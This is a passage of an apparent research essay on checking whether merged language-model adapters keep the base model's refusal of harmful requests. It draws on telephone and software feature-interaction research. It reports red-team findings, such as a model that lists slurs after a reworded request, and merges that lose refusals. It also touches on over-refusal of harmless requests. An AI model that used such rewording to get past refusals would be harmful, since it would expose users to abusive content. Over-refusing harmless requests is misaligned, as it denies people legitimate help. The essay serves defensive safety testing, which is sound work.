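The contest and the studies in the table covered at most two features at a time. Kawauchi and Ohta looked for interactions among three features in *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System*. They examined 120 combinations of services drawn from a set of 12 and detected 82 three-way interactions, in 42 of the combinations. If these figures are right, about a third of the combinations had a three-way interaction. But the figures come from a heuristic method that, as far as Kawauchi and Ohta knew, was the first for this purpose (*An Algorithm for Detecting 3-Way Feature Interactions*, 2004), so there was little to check the results against.

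Whether an interaction needs three features can also depend on how one analyses it. Suppose a train has one feature that raises an alarm when it detects smoke, a second that applies the brakes after an alarm, and a third that prevents emergency stops in tunnels. If there is smoke in a tunnel, all three contribute to the failure. But the second and third contradict each other, and a test of just those two would reveal this if someone raised the alarm by hand. Only a failure that no test of a pair could trigger would require testing all three together.

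It is unclear how common either kind is in practice. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues write in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* that researchers don't know enough about the kinds of interaction that occur in real systems. They propose classifying interactions partly by the number of features involved.

### The verdict of the surveys

After reviewing a decade of research, Keck and Kuehn concluded that no single approach could solve the problem, because interactions have too many sources. For instance, a method that finds contradictory requirements may not detect that two features compete for the same resource.

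A few years later, Calder and colleagues asked whether the field had made significant progress. They were pessimistic and concluded that the problem remained unsolved. Few on-line methods were in use, most experiments were small, and the research on development processes reported no experimental results. They found about four publications on formal methods (mathematical models and proofs of what features do) for every two on software engineering and one on on-line techniques, but formal methods had not yet brought clear advances in practice. It was hard to judge how much the research had helped industry because companies were reluctant to discuss their methods.

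They did not consider this the whole picture, however, because formal work had greatly improved the understanding of the problem. It had shown that adding features is non-monotonic. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more premises, but a statement that is true of a system can become false when one adds a feature. For example, "if Bob's line is free, a call to Bob rings his phone" is true of the basic telephone service but becomes false when Bob forwards all his calls. Engineers therefore can't assume that what they proved about a system still holds after they add a feature. Similarly, one can't assume that the result of a safety test on a single expert still holds after that expert is combined with others.

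### What changed when rival firms supplied the features

Deregulation made many of the existing methods harder to use. It required telephone companies to open their networks to other firms, which could then sell their own services. Calder and colleagues expected many more services and shorter development times. They also expected less information about each service, because competing firms keep the details of their products private. No one could have a complete list of services, because new ones would appear continuously.

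A company could still check its own services against each other before releasing them. But services from different firms might first run together on the network, where only on-line methods that needed no detailed knowledge of the services would work. Calder and colleagues therefore expected on-line methods to become more important, although these had not been particularly successful until then.

Deregulation also raised the question of whether a conflict between two firms' services should be fixed by one of the firms, the network operator, the company that wrote the software, or even the customer. Calder and colleagues thought that social, commercial and possibly legal forces would largely decide this. Some European telephone companies had already tried to assign the responsibility. Kolberg and Magill describe a joint project from 1995 to 1997 that separated the handling of interactions from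 the development of services. It created one role for checking services within a company and another for checking services from different companies.

### How far the comparison with merged models goes

The telephone industry's experience applies to merged models in some respects but not in others.

| | Telephone features | Experts in a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | Separate teams, later rival firms | Separate developers, often strangers on a public hub |
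| Number of combinations | Grows quickly with each new feature | Grows quickly with each new expert |
| Strength | Usually on or off | Any merge coefficient |
| States | Distinct, such as idle, ringing and busy | Continuous numbers in every layer |
| When a part acts | At known events, such as a call to a busy line | Potentially at every token |
| What the supplier discloses | Often what the feature does, but not its code | The weights, but often little about what they do |
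| Testing the combination before release | Difficult across rival firms | Possible for anyone who has the weights |

Independent development causes much the same problem in both fields. The developer of a mathematics adapter can't test it with every medical adapter that someone may later publish, just as the developer of a blocking feature couldn't anticipate every kind of forwarding. There are also soon too many combinations to test. Twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. If the 94,320 add-ons listed for the Qwen family all had the same base model, they would form about 4.4 billion pairs. The true number is smaller because the family includes several base models, but each pair can also be merged at many coefficients.

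The three causes above have counterparts in fine-tuned experts. Experts can be trained for conflicting goals, as when one learns to refuse harmful requests and another learns to grade them. Two experts compete for a shared resource if both change the weights that control refusal. And each expert learned its task inside the base model, so it relies on internal activations that another expert may alter.

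Interactions between merged experts, like those between telephone features, also require a judgement about intent. If a merged model refuses more requests than expected from its experts, the extra refusals are an improvement when the requests are harmful and a fault when they are not.

The most precise methods from telephone engineering depend on distinct states. A model checker can in principle visit every state of a small telephone network, but it still failed on a third of the feature pairs that du Bousquet's team tried. A language model has no comparable list of states, so exhaustive checking is not realistic for a merged model.

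Fine-tuned experts also lack readable specifications. An engineer can see from two short descriptions that call waiting and call forwarding both respond to a busy line. Comparing two task vectors, which may each consist of millions of numbers, does not show which requests will cause trouble. Many public models have no model card either.

Without known events, conflicts between experts are harder to resolve. A telephone switch can give one feature priority whenever a line is busy. In a plain merge, both experts' changes are always part of the weights, so the software never has a chance to choose between them. TIES does choose, but only once, separately for each weight, and by the size of the change. It can't apply a rule such as "the safety expert takes priority when a request is harmful".

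A merged model is easier to test before release than a deregulated telephone network, because a developer who downloads two adapters from strangers has everything needed to build the combined model and test it privately. The pessimistic conclusion about rival firms, that only on-line methods would work, therefore does not apply. The developer is also the obvious person to do the testing, since they know exactly which experts the merge contains and at what strength, while the people who trained the adapters may not know it exists.

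This developer usually lacks a list of requirements like the one each team in the contest had to write. The people who release a mathematics adapter may report its score on a mathematics test without saying what else must stay true when someone combines it with another expert. The contest suggests this gap is serious, because even the winning team missed interactions between well-described features when it had left out the relevant requirement.

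## Stating what each expert must keep true

The people who release an adapter can't know which other experts it will be merged with, so if they wrote down what must stay true of it, they would have to leave those experts out. Software engineers have studied whether requirements written this way can still expose interactions, and their usual example is an e-mail program.

### A rule that catches forwarding without mentioning it

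Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011), in *Feature-Aware Verification*, built an e-mail client as a product line, a family of programs made from a shared set of optional features. They followed a design by Hall that reflects AT&T's experience with e-mail. The basic client sends and receives messages. One feature encrypts outgoing messages if the client has the recipient's public key. Another decrypts incoming messages, and a third automatically forwards them to a different address.

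Email encryption and forwarding each work properly alone, but together they can expose an encrypted message. Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message while Bob is forwarding his mail to Dan. Bob's client decrypts the message and then forwards it. If the client doesn't have Dan's key, it can't encrypt the message again, so the message goes out in plain text and anyone who can read the traffic between Bob and Dan can read it.

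This failure violates the encryption feature's rule that a message that arrived encrypted must not leave unencrypted. Apel and colleagues turned the rule into a small monitor inside the program. Just before the client handles an incoming message, the monitor records in a hidden field whether the message is encrypted. Just after the client sends a message, the monitor checks that field and reports an error if the message arrived encrypted but left in plain text.

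This specification is feature-local. It refers only to encryption and to the basic client's two functions for incoming and outgoing mail. It catches the forwarding failure because forwarded mail must leave through the same outgoing function as all other mail. It would also catch a future feature that resends messages through this function.

Whoever writes the rule doesn't have to foresee the combination, but someone still has to check the combined program. Apel and colleagues did this for all 40 valid versions of the client. Their local rules exposed all nine interactions Hall had documented for it, and one he had not, in which the client forwards a message to someone who can't decrypt it.

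Local rules don't always do so well. *Feature-interaction detection based on feature-based specifications* (Apel, von Rhein and colleagues, 2013) examined ten existing systems with 56 specifications, 49 of them local. The local specifications exposed 24 of the 32 known interactions. The share ranged from all eight in an elevator controller to one of four in a file system.

One of the misses came from the e-mail client, where a feature for checking digital signatures needs to read a message's text. The natural rule is that the client may check a message's signature only if the message is readable. But the function that tests readability belongs to the encryption feature, so a developer who had never heard of that feature would have no reason to write the rule. Moving the function into the basic client would make the rule nominally local, but Apel and colleagues dismiss that move as a hack.

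Refusal of harmful requests suits local rules fairly well, because it is a property of the base model, which every expert's developer knows, and because the merged model always answers in text. Failures like the signature example are still possible. A medical expert may be tested only in English, and a translation expert may never be tested on medicine. If the merge of the two gave dangerous medical advice in Polish, neither set of tests would reveal it.

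### The objection that learned models have no specification

The e-mail rule works because a message is either encrypted or not. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) points out that developers use machine learning where they can't write such a rule. Its main example is an image-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues analysed in 2017. The system runs three models in turn. The first detects objects in the image, the second writes 500 plausible sentences about those objects, and the third picks the sentence that fits the image best.

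The system captioned one image "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence. The language model had written an odd sentence about it but ranked that sentence 108th. The ranking model then chose that sentence from a set in which none of the top sentences was particularly good. All three models contributed to the error, and without a specification we can't say which was at fault.

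Improving one model can also make the whole system worse. Another image showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, and the system captioned it "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and setting the confidence for the real objects to 100%. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person in the image. Perhaps the language model assigned a higher probability to glasses on a person than on a toy.

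In a program that calculates taxes, each part has a right answer for every input. If the parts for income, deductions and the printed return are all correct, so is the tax return, and fixing a bug in one part can only expose errors that already existed elsewhere. Accuracy scores don't combine this way, because a detector that is right on 95% of its own test images may make its errors on the images where the next model is most sensitive to them.

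The problem is worse in a merge. An engineer can inspect what the detector passed to the language model, but merged experts pass nothing to each other that anyone could inspect separately.

Kästner and colleagues address the objection that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either. Most specifications are informal documentation that covers only part of what a program does, and engineers build large systems anyway. They give the example of two plugins for the blogging software WordPress, one that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag and the forecast never appears.

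They propose giving each plugin a test that must pass whatever else is installed. The weather plugin's test checks that a post containing the tag displays a forecast. The test fails as soon as someone activates the smiley plugin, even if neither developer knew about the other. For a learned model, the test could be a set of examples and a minimum score. For instance, a self-driving car's traffic light detector should reliably find obvious traffic lights regardless of which other components the car has.

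They also recommend testing the complete system and documenting each component's goals and the resources it uses. They think the most promising designs isolate components or resolve conflicts by default, but both are hard in a merge, where the experts share matrices. Tests that accompany each component apply much more directly to merging.

### What could serve as an expert's specification

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between describing what a system should do and describing how to verify that it did it. "Refuse harmful requests" describes only what the system should do. The table lists four ways to specify how to verify it.

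| Specification | Example for a medical adapter | How to recheck it on a merge |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of requests to refuse | The model answers at most 5% of these 400 harmful requests | Send the same list and label the answers |
| A rule relating pairs of prompts | The model treats a request and its paraphrase alike | Send both prompts and compare the answers |
| A written policy applied by a judge model | The model does not recommend a dose without asking about other medicines | Send medical requests and have the same judge apply the policy |
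| A bound on the failure rate | With 95% confidence, the model answers at most 0.75% of such requests harmfully | Send a new sample of requests and calculate a new bound |

A developer can recheck all four conditions on any merge, because they concern only the model's inputs and outputs. They differ in which unsafe behaviour they miss.

A fixed list of requests is the simplest option. Ma and colleagues used one for their benchmark, and also kept the system prompt, chat template and sampling settings the same for every merge. A fixed list also lets you compare models request by request. If a merge answers 40 requests that the base model refused and refuses 40 that the base model answered, its attack success rate is unchanged, but comparing individual requests shows 40 new failures. The corresponding rule is that the merge must refuse every harmful request the base model refuses. Like the encryption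 rule, it refers only to the base model and not to any other expert.

However, testing a model on a fixed list of prompts cannot show how it will respond to others. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) sent 97 prompts from a public benchmark to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and both models refused more than 95% of them. The researchers then tried 1,836 altered versions. Claude had refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group, but it listed slurs when the researchers reworded the request and named another group. It did so again in four repetitions.

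Rules about pairs of prompts, used in a technique called metamorphic testing, address this weakness. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that generates variants of an input and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as they should, so nobody has to label the correct answer in advance. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 such rules from earlier research. The technique can also find unnecessary refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces 10,000 prompts in groups of paraphrases, to find cases where a model accepts one wording of a harmless request and refuses another.

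The weakness of these rules is that a consistently unsafe model satisfies them. A merged model that no longer refuses anything treats a harmful request and its paraphrase alike, by answering both. A test of this kind therefore has to start from a list of requests that the model must refuse. Such tests can also raise false alarms. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which Claude or GPT-5.5 seemed to refuse a prompt but comply with its altered version. Moshood and colleagues checked these by hand and found that only 19 were real failures on a request with the same harmful intent.

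A written policy can cover situations that no list includes, but it is often harder to test than it sounds. Moshood and colleagues extracted 56 safety claims from the two models' system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's safety. Prompts could test only 29 of them, and the benchmark contained a suitable prompt for only 17. Many of the others concerned training or internal safeguards. Such claims are of little use for a merge because they don't show how the merged model behaves. For example, "We removed dangerous examples from the training data" stays true of the medical expert whatever it is merged with.

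Policies from different suppliers can also contradict each other, as those of the grading and refusal experts described earlier would. Apel and colleagues avoided a similar problem, interactions among specifications, in their e-mail client by not letting one feature's specification modify another's.

### What a bound on the failure rate establishes

A bound on the failure rate looks the most rigorous of the four, and it's also the easiest to misuse. Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen harmful request harmfully with probability p. The chance that it gives no harmful answers to 400 independent requests is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

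p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.0075

If n requests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which gives the 0.75% stated earlier for 400 requests. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. With four failures in 400 requests, the bound would be about 2.3%.

The bound holds only for the model tested and for requests drawn in the same way. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, the bound rises from 0.75% to about 0.93%.

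Suppose that the mathematics expert and the medical expert have each passed with no failures. The bounds on their failure rates don't limit how often the merge fails, because the merge is a third model and can fail on requests that both experts refuse, as in the earlier example of two backup mechanisms. Adding the two bounds to conclude that the merge fails on at most 1.5% of requests would be valid if the merge could fail only on requests where at least one expert fails. Testing each expert on a million requests would tighten both bounds, but the merge could still fail on requests that both experts refuse.

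The two bounds allow a very unsafe merge even without any interaction. In the earlier example, where effects add in log-odds, each expert's rate of 0.4% was well within the bound, but the merged model answered 26.9% of the harmful requests.

The solution is to test the merge itself, which gives it its own bound. A developer who tests several merges has to account for how many they test. If they test 20 merges on 400 requests each and want to be 95% confident in all the bounds together, a merge with no failures has a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.75%. Choosing a merge because it passed and then quoting 0.75% would overstate the evidence.

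### Tests that travel with the adapter

The closest practical equivalent to a feature-local specification is therefore a portable test. An expert's developer would publish it with the adapter, and others would rerun it on every merge that includes the adapter. Most of the test could be a fixed list of prompts, supplemented by paraphrases and a written policy for the judge. The mathematics adapter would come with a mathematics test, and the medical adapter with harmful medical requests. The base model's developer would supply the general refusal test, because every expert is supposed to preserve the base model's refusals.

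A portable test has to specify the prompts, chat template, sampling settings, judge and its version, and passing score, because the result depends on all of them. It should also include harmless requests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on harmful requests, cyber misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability. One version trained for code scored 3 points worse than the original on harmful requests but 13 points better on unnecessary refusals. A single score could hide this difference.

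The test must also name the exact base model. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked whether 80 randomly chosen public adapters matched the base model and changed its weights by more than a negligible amount. Only 7.5% passed. In one merge, an adapter made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 increased the loss on a school mathematics test from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Such checks take little effort, but Aharon and colleagues note that a harmful adapter can pass them.

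Developers should run the tests on the exact weights they intend to release. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) checked whether models still gave the same answers when single adapters were added to the base model's 16-bit weights instead of being kept separate. The standard, set beforehand, was that at least 99% of 3,406 answers stay the same and the main scores move by at most 2 points. Only 3 of 51 models met it, probably in part because rounding erased some of the smallest weight changes. If storing one adapter differently can change the answers, an earlier test of that adapter is a poor substitute for testing the final merge.

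Recent proposals contain parts of this idea. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "safety card" on which developers record how a model responds to direct requests, paraphrases and jailbreaks, and which judge they used. The card states that its safety claims apply only to one release, and that merging requires a new evaluation. This is the right rule for merges, but the card is mainly a form to fill in. It doesn't necessarily give the next developer the test to run, and benchmark results are optional.

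Hugging Face's hub already has much of the technical machinery. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a dataset's owner can register it as a benchmark by adding a file that describes how to run it. Scores go into a separate folder with each model, and a score gets a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own service. EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation results, explains that the standard file format lets anyone reproduce a benchmark. This matters because, as *Every Eval Ever* (2026) notes in proposing a common format for results, different evaluation tools give different scores.

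The system is still under development, and it records scores for individual models but does not specify which tests a merge must pass because of the adapters it contains. An adapter could list its required benchmarks in a similar file, and merging software could then collect the lists from all the adapters and run those benchmarks on the merged model. This seems a small technical change, but many developers would have to change their habits. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) notes that the hub does not enforce a standard model card, so even the name of the base model may be missing. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) adds that poor documentation makes it hard to choose adapters for merging.

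Suppliers also have an incentive to choose tests that their adapters pass easily, and anyone can train a model to do well on a published list. A developer who merges adapters from strangers should therefore add harmful requests the suppliers have not seen, including some that combine the experts' fields. Testing a single merge is manageable, since seven adapters with 400 requests each require 2,800 answers. However, the developer needs another 2,800 after every change to a coefficient or an adapter.

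## Checking many combinations without testing each one

A developer who releases one merge can test it, but a hub that wants to warn its users about dangerous combinations, or a company that lets customers combine adapters freely, has many more to test. If 10,000 adapters share a base model, they form 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Sending 400 harmful requests to every pair would produce about 20 billion answers to label, even with fixed coefficients. If each adapter's coefficient can take five values, each pair has 25 versions, for a total of about 1.25 billion merges.

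The number of possible versions in a software product line grows just as quickly. A program with n optional features can have up to 2ⁿ versions, so 33 features can allow more versions than there are people on Earth. Engineers can check every version, check a well-chosen sample, check the whole family in a single run, or check each feature separately under an assumption about the other features.

### Testing every merge

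Apel and colleagues write the most direct approach as a rule. A product line is free of faults if

program(p) ⊨ rules(f) for every valid version p and every feature f in p

Here program(p) is the code of version p, and rules(f) is the specification of feature f. Leaving out invalid versions saves a lot of work. The e-mail client's ten features could give up to 1,024 versions, but only 40 are valid, partly because some features depend on others.

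A hub could shorten its list in a similar way. If only 7.5% of the 10,000 adapters passed basic checks, as in the random sample that Aharon and colleagues audited, the remaining 750 would form 280,875 pairs. Testing each pair with 400 requests would take about 112 million answers, which is expensive but perhaps affordable for a large company. The estimate is rough because the sample included only 80 adapters. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%, which would leave between about 45,000 and 1.3 million pairs.

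Testing every merge requires no assumption about how experts combine, and it works with any merging method. It is probably the best choice for a small collection. Seven adapters have 128 combinations, including the base model alone, so testing each combination on 400 requests would require 51,200 answers. But adding an eighth adapter would double that total.

### Covering every pair with a few merges

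Many software faults appear when just two or three particular settings are combined. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a small table of versions in which every combination of two settings occurs at least once. The one below covers four adapters in five merges, out of 16 possible combinations.

| Merge | Mathematics | Code | Medical | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – |
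| 2 | – | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | – |

For any two adapters, at least one merge contains both, at least one contains only the first, at least one contains only the second, and merge 1 contains neither. Settings can also have more than two values. An example in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) covers four settings with three values each in 10 tests, while testing every combination would take 81. For adapters, the three values could be coefficients of 0, ½ and 1.

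The number of tests grows slowly as adapters are added. For 10,000 adapters, 17 merges cover all 49,995,000 pairs. One merge is left empty, and each adapter goes into nine of the other 16, with no two adapters assigned the same nine. There are 11,440 ways to choose nine merges from 16, which is enough for every adapter. Any two of these sets overlap because 9 + 9 is more than 16, so every pair of adapters occurs together in at least one merge. Since the two sets differ but are the same size, each adapter also occurs in at least one merge without the other.

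The evidence that covering arrays find faults comes from ordinary software. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), research on real systems indicates that testing all pairs of settings would detect 70% of faults, testing all triples would detect 90%, and testing all groups of six would detect every fault in the systems examined. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) reports about half for pairs and over 99% for groups of six.

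These percentages may not apply to merged models. When small losses of refusal accumulate, no small group of experts causes the failure on its own. In the earlier example of seven experts that each lower a margin of 3 by 0.5, no group of five or fewer fails.

A more basic problem is that each of the 17 merges, except the empty one, contains about 5,600 adapters, and even much smaller merges can lose skills. When Aharon and colleagues added four adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the share of programming problems solved fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. A merge of thousands would presumably produce nonsense, which a judge would label harmless, so the merge would pass even if it contained an unsafe pair.

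Software testers call this masking, and it can happen in smaller merges too. Suppose the mathematics and code adapters together have a refusal margin of −1, but the medical and translation adapters each raise the margin by 2. In the table, the unsafe pair occurs only in merges 4 and 5, and both times either the medical or the translation adapter raises the margin to 1. All five merges pass, but a customer who combines only mathematics and code gets an unsafe model.

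Large adapters can also hide the effects of small ones. *DisTaC* (2025) found that a single task vector with a large norm (its overall size) made every merging method perform worse, with losses of up to 14%. The merged model followed the large vector almost entirely and lost most of what the small ones contributed. Such differences occur in practice. The mathematics adapter Aharon and colleagues used had a norm of 16.6, while the other three had norms between 1.1 and 1.7. If a tester lowers all the coefficients until the large adapter stops doing damage, the small ones are no longer at the strength a customer would use.

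One remedy is to include each pair in several merges, with different other adapters each time. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes arrays with this property. Another is to limit the number of adapters per merge, but this removes most of the saving. A merge of four adapters contains six pairs, so covering all pairs of 10,000 adapters would take at least 8.3 million merges. Even with nine adapters per merge, it would take about 1.4 million. The method looks more practical for a company with 20 adapters of its own, because 35 merges of four can cover all 190 pairs.

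When a merge fails, a covering array shows that a fault exists but generally not which combination caused it, as *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) points out. Locating arrays solve this by arranging the tests so that each possible faulty combination produces a different pattern of failures. With merges of four experts, testing the six pairs in the failed merge separately is probably simpler. If all six pass, the cause may be a group of three or accumulation.

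### Checking the whole family in one run

Apel and colleagues also checked all versions of the e-mail client at once. Their technique, variability encoding, builds a single program that contains the code of every feature and an on/off switch for each. Where a feature changes a function, the program runs either the changed or the original version, depending on the switch. A logical formula excludes invalid combinations of switches. The model checker does not set the switches in advance, so it has to consider every valid setting. The rule becomes

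combined program ⊨ rules(f) for every feature f

If the combined program satisfies the rules of every feature, so does every version. Apel and colleagues proved that the combined program, with its switches set for a particular version, breaks a rule exactly when that version does, so the check finds every violation and reports no false ones. The proof requires that every version is free of type errors and that the features always combine in the same order.

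Proving that an interaction did not occur was about ten times faster with the combined program than with separate checks of each version. A proof has to cover every state the software can reach, and the model checker could examine the code that versions share once instead of once per version.

When an interaction did exist, checking the versions one by one usually found it 10 to 100 times faster than checking the combined program, because each version is simpler and the search can stop at the first faulty one. How soon that happens depends on how many versions are faulty. An interaction between encryption and decryption occurs in all 40, so the first check finds it. One between encryption and signature checking occurs in only eight, so finding it takes 4.6 checks on average if the order is random. If only one version were faulty, the average would be 20.5. Apel and colleagues therefore suggest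 checking some versions individually early in development, when faults are common, and relying more on the combined program later.

A merge has a natural counterpart to the combined program. Take the formula for plain addition,

merged weights = base weights + a₁τ₁ + a₂τ₂ + … + aₙτₙ

and let each aᵢ be either 0 or 1. Each aᵢ is then a switch for one expert. Setting a₁ and a₂ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the merge of the first two experts. The correctness theorem needs no separate proof here, because the formula is the definition of the merge. If each aᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1, the family also includes every merge with coefficients in that range. It does not include merges made with TIES, because what TIES keeps of one task vector depends on which others are present.

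The same construction may not save as much work for merged experts. Two versions of the e-mail client run mostly the same code, so the model checker could reuse its work. But switching on one expert in a merge can alter the activations in every later layer, even for requests unrelated to that expert, which leaves a verifier much less to reuse.

### What neural-network verifiers can do with a family of merges

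*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for networks whose weights can vary. It accepts weights of the form W + α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + …, where each α can be any number in a given interval. If the matrices M are the experts' weight changes, this is the merging formula above.

A small example shows how one calculation can cover a whole family. Suppose two adapters change only the last layer. For a certain harmful prompt, the base model gives the token "refuse" a score of 5 and the token "answer" a score of 2, so its margin is 3. The mathematics adapter lowers the score for "refuse" by 1 and raises the score for "answer" by 0.5. The medical adapter changes them by 0.5 each in the same directions. The margin of the merge is then

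3 − 1.5a₁ − a₂

Its lowest value is 0.5, reached when both coefficients are 1. This proves that every merge of the two adapters with coefficients between 0 and 1 favours refusing this prompt, so these merges need no further tests on it.

Each additional expert adds one term per layer, however large its matrices are. Zubair and colleagues prove that their description of the layer's output is exact when the input is fixed and only one layer changes. When several layers change, products such as a₁a₂ appear, just as two weights in a row produced a joint term in an earlier section. The verifier then replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no unsafe output, the whole family is safe. If it contains one, the check doesn't show whether any actual merge would produce it.

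So far, this works only for small networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a network with five hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits. They allowed the weights in one layer to vary by 0.2% of that layer's weight range and proved that 69 of 100 images would keep the correct label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The result for the other 31 was undecided. Verification becomes much slower when wide layers or several layers change. Adapters for Llama-3.1-8B can change 224 matrices, and the tool does not yet handle attention or models that generate text token by token.

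Most other verifiers keep the weights fixed and vary the input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report tests of the leading ones. The largest network in the tests was an image classifier with 138 million weights. Two vision transformers, which are closer to language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification easier. The language task used classifiers with 4,000 weights, which sort sentences that a larger model has converted into lists of 30 numbers. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 58 times as large as the image classifier and more than 100,000 times as large as either vision transformer.

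If the prompt is fixed, checking a family of merges involves fewer unknowns than these tasks. Only the coefficients are unknown, so five adapters give five unknowns, whereas an image can have thousands. This probably makes checking easier, since several of the tools split the range of possible inputs and check each piece. One benchmark in the competition has networks of up to 68 million weights but only five inputs.

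General-purpose verifiers may also be able to treat the coefficients as inputs. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) presents a way to calculate bounds for many kinds of network, including transformers, and also applies it to a network's weights. The winner of the 2026 competition builds on their software. The competition's new specification format, unlike the old one, can describe properties of two networks at once, so it could express the rule that a merge must refuse whatever the base model refuses. The tools may improve quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

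For full-sized language models, guarantees exist for one model and one prompt at a time. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explain that ordinary verifiers cannot handle a model that chooses each token at random and continues from that choice. Their method explores the tree of possible answers, starting with the most likely ones, and a checking program labels each completed answer as acceptable or not. If acceptable answers have a total probability of 0.7, unacceptable ones 0.1 and unexplored ones 0.2, the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.7 and 0.9, and exploring more of the tree narrows that range.

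Wadhwa and colleagues applied this method to models with 4 to 70 billion weights, checking for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. With the same amount of computation, the method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as one based on random sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Such a bound can prove a merge unsafe but can never prove it safe. Either method would make a test of one merge more informative, but a developer would have to repeat the test for every merge and every prompt.

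A statistical guarantee is weaker but easier to obtain. If a developer searches all 49,995,000 pairs for one that gives no harmful answers to 400 requests, allowing for the search raises the 95% upper bound on that pair's rate of harmful answers from 0.75% to about 5%. The increase is this small because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) shows that several merging methods allow similar useful bounds on how much worse a merge will do on new data than on the data used to choose it. But a bound for the chosen merge does not show that the other combinations are safe.

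### Checking each expert under an assumption about the others

The fourth approach, assume-guarantee reasoning, checks each feature only once. Engineers prove that a feature works correctly as long as the rest of the program meets some condition, and then check that the rest meets it. For example, the e-mail client's encryption feature might work correctly as long as no other feature sends out a message after decrypting it. Automatic forwarding violates this condition, and an engineer can discover that without analysing the two features together.

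Fisler and Krishnamurthi, later joined by Li, developed methods of this type for software features. As Apel and colleagues describe them, checking a single feature shows which parts of a specification it satisfies by itself and which parts depend on other features. The result serves as an interface: when someone combines the feature with others, they need to check only the parts that depend on other features. Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler tried this on the same e-mail design that Apel and colleagues used. Their model checker returns "true", "false" or, when a property depends on features outside the check, "unknown".

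For experts in a merge, the assumption has to concern something that anyone can measure without knowing what the other expert does. The simplest candidate is the size of its task vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the base model with expert A has a refusal margin of m for a certain request. Suppose also that, starting from this model, no weight change of size s lowers the margin by more than L × s. The number L then limits how sensitive the margin is to changes in the weights. Adding expert B is one such change, so

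margin of base + A + B ≥ m − L × (size of B)

The merge is therefore safe for this request whenever L × (size of B) is less than m.

With m = 2 and L = 0.5, a B of size 3 can lower the margin by at most 1.5, which leaves at least 0.5, so the merge is safe. If B has size 5, it could lower the margin by as much as 2.5, to −0.5. The merge may still be safe, but the bound doesn't prove it. The bound proves safety only when B's size is below m/L, which is 4 here. For the B of size 5, a developer could reduce its coefficient to 0.7, so that the added change has size 3.5 and the margin is at least 0.25.

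The bound covers interaction as well as accumulation, because L limits the effect of any change on the model that already contains A, including changes that would be harmless to the base model alone. This requires L to hold for all changes up to the size of B. Measuring the slope at base + A is not enough, because the margin may fall faster further away.

Each of the 10,000 adapters would then need only one analysis, to find its m and L. A computer could check all 49,995,000 pairs in seconds, because each check only compares two numbers. Larger merges are no harder to check, because the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. If the other experts have sizes of 1, 1.2 and 1.5, their combined size is at most 3.7, which is within the limit of 4.

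Expert A's developer could publish the limit with the adapter, stating that it "refuses these requests as long as everything else in the merge has a total size below 4". Like the e-mail rules, this statement mentions no other feature. For a list of requests, the developer would publish the smallest limit among those the expert refuses. Requests that it already answers have a negative margin, so no limit can guarantee refusal.

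### Why the margin bound is probably too loose for large models

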